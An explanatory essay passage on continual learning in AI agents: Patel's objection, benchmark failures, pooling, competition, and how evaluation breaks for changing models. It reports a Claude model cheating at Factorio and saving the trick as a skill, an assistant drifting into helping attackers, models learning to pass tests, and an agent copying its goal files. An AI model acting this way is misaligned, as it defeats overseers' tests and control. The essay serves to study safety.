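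An employer can cause similar trouble just by adding tools. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents a growing set of tools, skills and specialist helpers. With the larger set, some agents failed tasks they had solved with the smaller one, although their weights hadn't changed and they carried over no experience. A person given ten new programs at work may also pick the wrong one, but she can usually still do the tasks she did last week.

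### Methods that work well enough

Once an agent has something that works, it may stop looking for anything better. In *LongDS-Bench*, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in an analysis than early on. They relied more on what they had already built and did less exploring and checking. Some of this is sensible, because an agent that has already cleaned the data needn't clean it again. But if it made a mistake in the cleaning, it is less likely to notice when it checks less.

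Agents can also replace a strong early solution with a worse one because of unreliable tests, as Qin and colleagues saw in research agents. More exploration alone would make this happen more often. Agents need to get better at judging how far to trust a result.

Ordinary RL may encourage agents to stick with what has worked. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task partway through and measured how often it continued with actions that suited the old one. Ordinary RL increased this in all three test environments, and the model paid less attention to the text of the task. Adding training on altered tasks weakened the habit and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points compared with ordinary RL. The model had only 4 billion weights, so the effect may differ in larger ones. The results suggest that whether updating an agent's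 weights fixes this failure depends on what the training rewards. An agent that updated itself at work, with praise as the reward, could easily become more fixed in its habits.

### Which failures support the objection

If a fresh copy of the same model would avoid a failure after a sentence or two of advice, the agent has a problem with judgement, checking or record-keeping. A failure supports the continual learning objection only when the model has been given the lesson and still can't do the work, or when nobody can put the lesson into words.

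There is some evidence that written lessons fall short in this way. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents analysed their own mistakes on GAIA, a test of questions that require web searches and other tools. Agents scored 10.3 percentage points higher with these lessons trained into a small set of added weights than with the lessons in their context. This favours weight updates, but, as with notes, the system needs a way to pick the right set. An agent with the added weights for the wrong task did worse than one with none.

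*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) also found that memory from other kinds of work made agents better at fixing software but worse at operating simulated apps. When the researchers carried over only the added weights, the results were mixed.

| Failure | Outcome | Bearing on the objection |
|---|---|---|
| No progress over 30 games, with the rulebook at hand | No improvement | Supports it, unless lost records of earlier games were the cause |
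| Repeating a mistake with the written lesson in context | Repetition | Supports it, if training on the lesson works better |
| Using an outdated tool call | Repetition | Ordinary unreliability, because a check prevents it |
| Idling after a few hours | Decline | Ordinary unreliability, because a reset helps |
| Forgetting a reason after compaction | Decline | Ordinary unreliability, because a stored note prevents it |
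| Writing code that gets harder to extend | Decline | Partly supports it |

The last case is the hardest to classify. Better training before release would probably help, since models can already write cleaner code when a prompt tells them to. But programmers learn to avoid shortcuts largely by dealing with the consequences of their own. An engineer who spends a miserable week untangling a function remembers writing it and is more careful with the next one. In *SlopCodeBench*, the agent that has to untangle the function starts in a new conversation, with no record of why the code looks as it does, so it doesn't find out that the earlier shortcut was its own.

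## What the two sides expect if agents do learn in deployment

The second half of Patel's objection is much more optimistic about AI. When a programmer learns from a mistake, only she and perhaps a few colleagues benefit. But in his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that copies of one AI model could do different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought such an AI might quickly become a superintelligence, even if nobody found a better algorithm after that.

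A million copies of a model, each working for one day, do as much work as one person does in 4,000 years, at 250 working days a year. But many of those days would be similar, so the model would learn less than 4,000 years' worth.

In December 2025, Patel described how agents might pool what they learn, using a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do their jobs and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on them in batches. Cursor already does something like this for one product, and Anthropic's Dreams lets agents share notes, but neither combines lessons from very different occupations.

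Like central training, pooling would do little for the parts of a job that are specific to one workplace, and a company may not want to share what an agent learned there. Pooling would help most with general skills, including adapting quickly to a new workplace.

### Why the gains might come slowly

By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that one lab would make some initial progress, users would soon see roughly how the feature worked, and competitors would copy it.

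He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law, for example

errors with n copies = errors with one copy × n^(−α)

Patel gives no value for α. If α were 0.1, a thousand copies would halve the error rate, and halving it again would take a million.

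A commenter on the essay replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would see something important. Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 years of work. A thousand copies have about a 1% chance of encountering it in a year, while a million copies would encounter it about ten times. Whether that matters depends on the job, since a bookkeeper can usually ask someone about a rare case, but a rare case may lead a researcher to her most important discovery.

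In a comment on the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the jump to superintelligence might be less rapid if learning efficiently from each experience takes a lot of computation. If learning from an hour of work took 99 times as much computation as doing the work, the computing power for a million ordinary agents would support only 10,000 that learn.

The cost of learning matters less for common skills, because returns diminish as more copies learn the same job. A developer could let a few thousand copies learn it and pass the results to the rest. The cost matters more for local knowledge, since every workplace needs its own learner. If learning is expensive, excellent general-purpose agents could therefore arrive well before an AI video editor that knows Patel's taste.

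### What Patel expects for competition

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August, Patel (2026) considers what would change for AI companies and their customers. He expects being ahead to become more valuable, because the best model would attract the most users and the hardest work, and would improve faster from users' feedback.

This is hard to reconcile with his point in December that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition. With α at 0.1, a company with ten times as many copies at work would have an error rate only about a fifth lower. That would be useful, but a rival could make up for it in other ways.

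His argument about switching costs is stronger. At present, a programmer can start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If an agent had spent months learning how a company works, changing supplier would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the agent's developer could charge more. A rival that copied the learning method would still lack what the agent knows about that customer. Switching would be easier if the agent kept its lessons in written notes rather than updated weights, because the customer could give the notes, but not the weights, to another company's model.

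Patel expects customers to anticipate this and resist. Developers might then offer discounts to companies that let a model train on their work, or withhold the best models from those that refuse.

He also thinks personal weights would favour large organisations. A processor has to read a model's weights from memory whether it is producing one text or thousands, so it is more efficient to serve many requests together. For a model like DeepSeek V3, Patel puts the most efficient number at more than 2,400 texts at once. A big company might have that much work for its own version of the weights, but a single user might need over a hundred times as much computing power per text. Small LoRA files would avoid most of this inefficiency, because customers could still share the main model.

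Patel predicts that if models learned mainly from use, developers would have a reason to shorten the period before public release, when they now do much of their safety testing. He says that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, that delay would mean four months of lost learning, and a competitor with a weaker model could catch up by releasing it sooner.

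### Testing a model that keeps changing

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tests between training and release. Patel argues that this stage would lose its meaning if a model changed every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He concludes that governments should not lock in a safety regime now. But a government could write regular inspections into law today, so his argument is a better case against rules that rely on pre-release tests than against regulating soon. Inspections would also leave gaps, since a quarterly inspection of a model that updates daily would cover about one version in 90.

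The AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave at Harvard and Stanford, explains why developers can't simply repeat their current tests. Before a major release, they run fixed benchmarks, have people try to provoke bad behaviour, and publish the results in a document called a model card. These results describe the model at release, and the process is too expensive to run continually. She asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce

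500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000

new versions a day.

Chan says the same about the training that teaches a model to behave well, which she considers too large and expensive to repeat. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that she is too pessimistic about small updates. But Cursor's published tests mostly measure how well the model programs, and checking for dangerous abilities can require experts and a lot of time.

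Further training can also undo good behaviour without anyone intending it. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen with an imaginary programming assistant. The assistant refuses to help attack a computer system, and the user replies that he is a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so the assistant gets good feedback when it gives in. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses much less often and sometimes helps criminals too.

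Regular testing could even teach a model to pass the tests. A tester can partly prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it, so the model in use never learns from the test. But if the developer keeps only the versions that pass, it may still select models that behave well mainly during tests.

Chan mentions two methods that might still work. One is to have a separate program check what the model does while it is in use. The other is to test for things that should stay the same whatever the model learns. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night as it does during the day, even after the laws change. A tester can notice a difference between its day and night driving without knowing the new laws. Chan says researchers have not yet applied either method to models that keep learning, and she doubts the methods would be enough.

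The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a model can drift from the tested version before it automatically gets a new evaluation. But if one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a model could reverse its answers to all the dangerous ones and hardly change on average, so the measure of drift would have to give extra weight to the cases that matter most. The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check directly whether the parts of a network that produce refusals are still intact, but it acknowledges that tools for doing this in a changing model don't exist yet.

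Learning could change an agent's goals as well as its abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on LessWrong, compares this to how jobs change people. Someone paid by the hour may become less honest about their hours, and a salesman may get better at manipulating people. Developers can choose training material carefully, but they have much less control over what an agent's job rewards. Cursor's model, for example, learned to avoid risky edits because of what its job rewarded.

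### Which problems remain if only notes change

Some of these problems can arise without any change to the weights. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings can change what a fixed model does across sessions. It recommends testing whole histories of use that vary what users reveal and in what order, when they disagree with the model, and how long they pause between sessions. No tester could cover every history, because even ten lessons can come in about 3.6 million orders.

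Developers could fill an agent's memory with artificial notes before testing it, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that these notes would be realistic enough, because an agent's real notes build on one another over months of work. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes letting systems learn in a controlled setting before release, seeing what they can turn into, and then trying to forecast how they will change in use.

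Bad lessons can also persist and spread as text. The copy of Claude Sonnet 5 that cheated at Factorio saved the trick as a reusable skill, even though its weights were frozen. If other agents had shared its files, they could have used the trick too. An agent might also decide that being helpful matters more than being honest. If it has no memory, that conclusion disappears at the end of the session, but an agent that takes notes can pass it on to later sessions. Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent could copy the files that define its personality and goals without having to steal the model's weights.

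| Problem | If only notes change | If weights change too |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release go out of date | Yes, because the notes affect behaviour | Yes, and the model's underlying abilities can change |
| Copies diverge | Yes, but people can compare their notes | Yes, and the differences are hard to read |
| A bad lesson spreads | Yes, if agents share notes | Yes, if the developer pools updates |
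| New training overwrites safety training | No, though a note can lead to unsafe behaviour | Yes |
| Someone has to remove a bad lesson | Delete the note and any others based on it | Usually go back to an earlier version |

Notes are therefore safer mainly because people can read and delete them. The LessWrong post adds that readable memories could make an agent easier to supervise than one with no memory, since a monitor could check what it has learned as well as what it does. Learning in deployment could also let a developer correct a fault soon after it appeared, and an agent with a good record of its past actions could explain them better. These benefits depend on somebody checking the notes, which gets harder as they accumulate.

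### Leaving continual learning out for safety's sake

In the February 2026 interview *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei whether agents might lose their good values once they learned continuously. Amodei replied that fixed weights make the problem easier, because a developer is dealing with the same agent everywhere. He said continual learning would bring new problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that developers could perhaps make AI systems safe "by not having them do continual learning". He was sceptical that countries would agree to this, but didn't think the idea was hopeless.

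The prospects for an agreement to give up continual learning depend on who is right about the objection. Earlier in the interview, Amodei said countries would not agree to stop building more powerful models because the commercial and military value was too great. They would lose little by giving up continual learning if Amodei is right that agents can do most jobs without it. But if Patel is right that it would make models vastly more valuable, they would be almost as tempted to break this agreement as one on more powerful models. An agreement would also have to define continual learning. Companies already sell agents that keep notes, but Amodei probably had weight updates in mind, since he was contrasting continual learning with fixed weights.

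The same month, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning. A developer can research a method and decide not to release it, so the public may not be able to tell how far the research has got. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says it is somewhat unlikely that companies will give the general public agents whose weights can change without limit. They might use such agents internally and regularly release tested, frozen snapshots. Customers' agents would then still not update their weights at work, even if the developer had solved continual learning.

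In that case, Patel's second premise would still be true of the products on sale, but his fifth, that nobody will find a method within a few years, would be false. Frozen weights in 2029 would not alone show whether he had been right about the difficulty or companies were holding back, since a company that had failed to solve the problem could say it had chosen caution. Better evidence would come from what developers' own research agents do, or from open-weight models, which anyone can continue to train.
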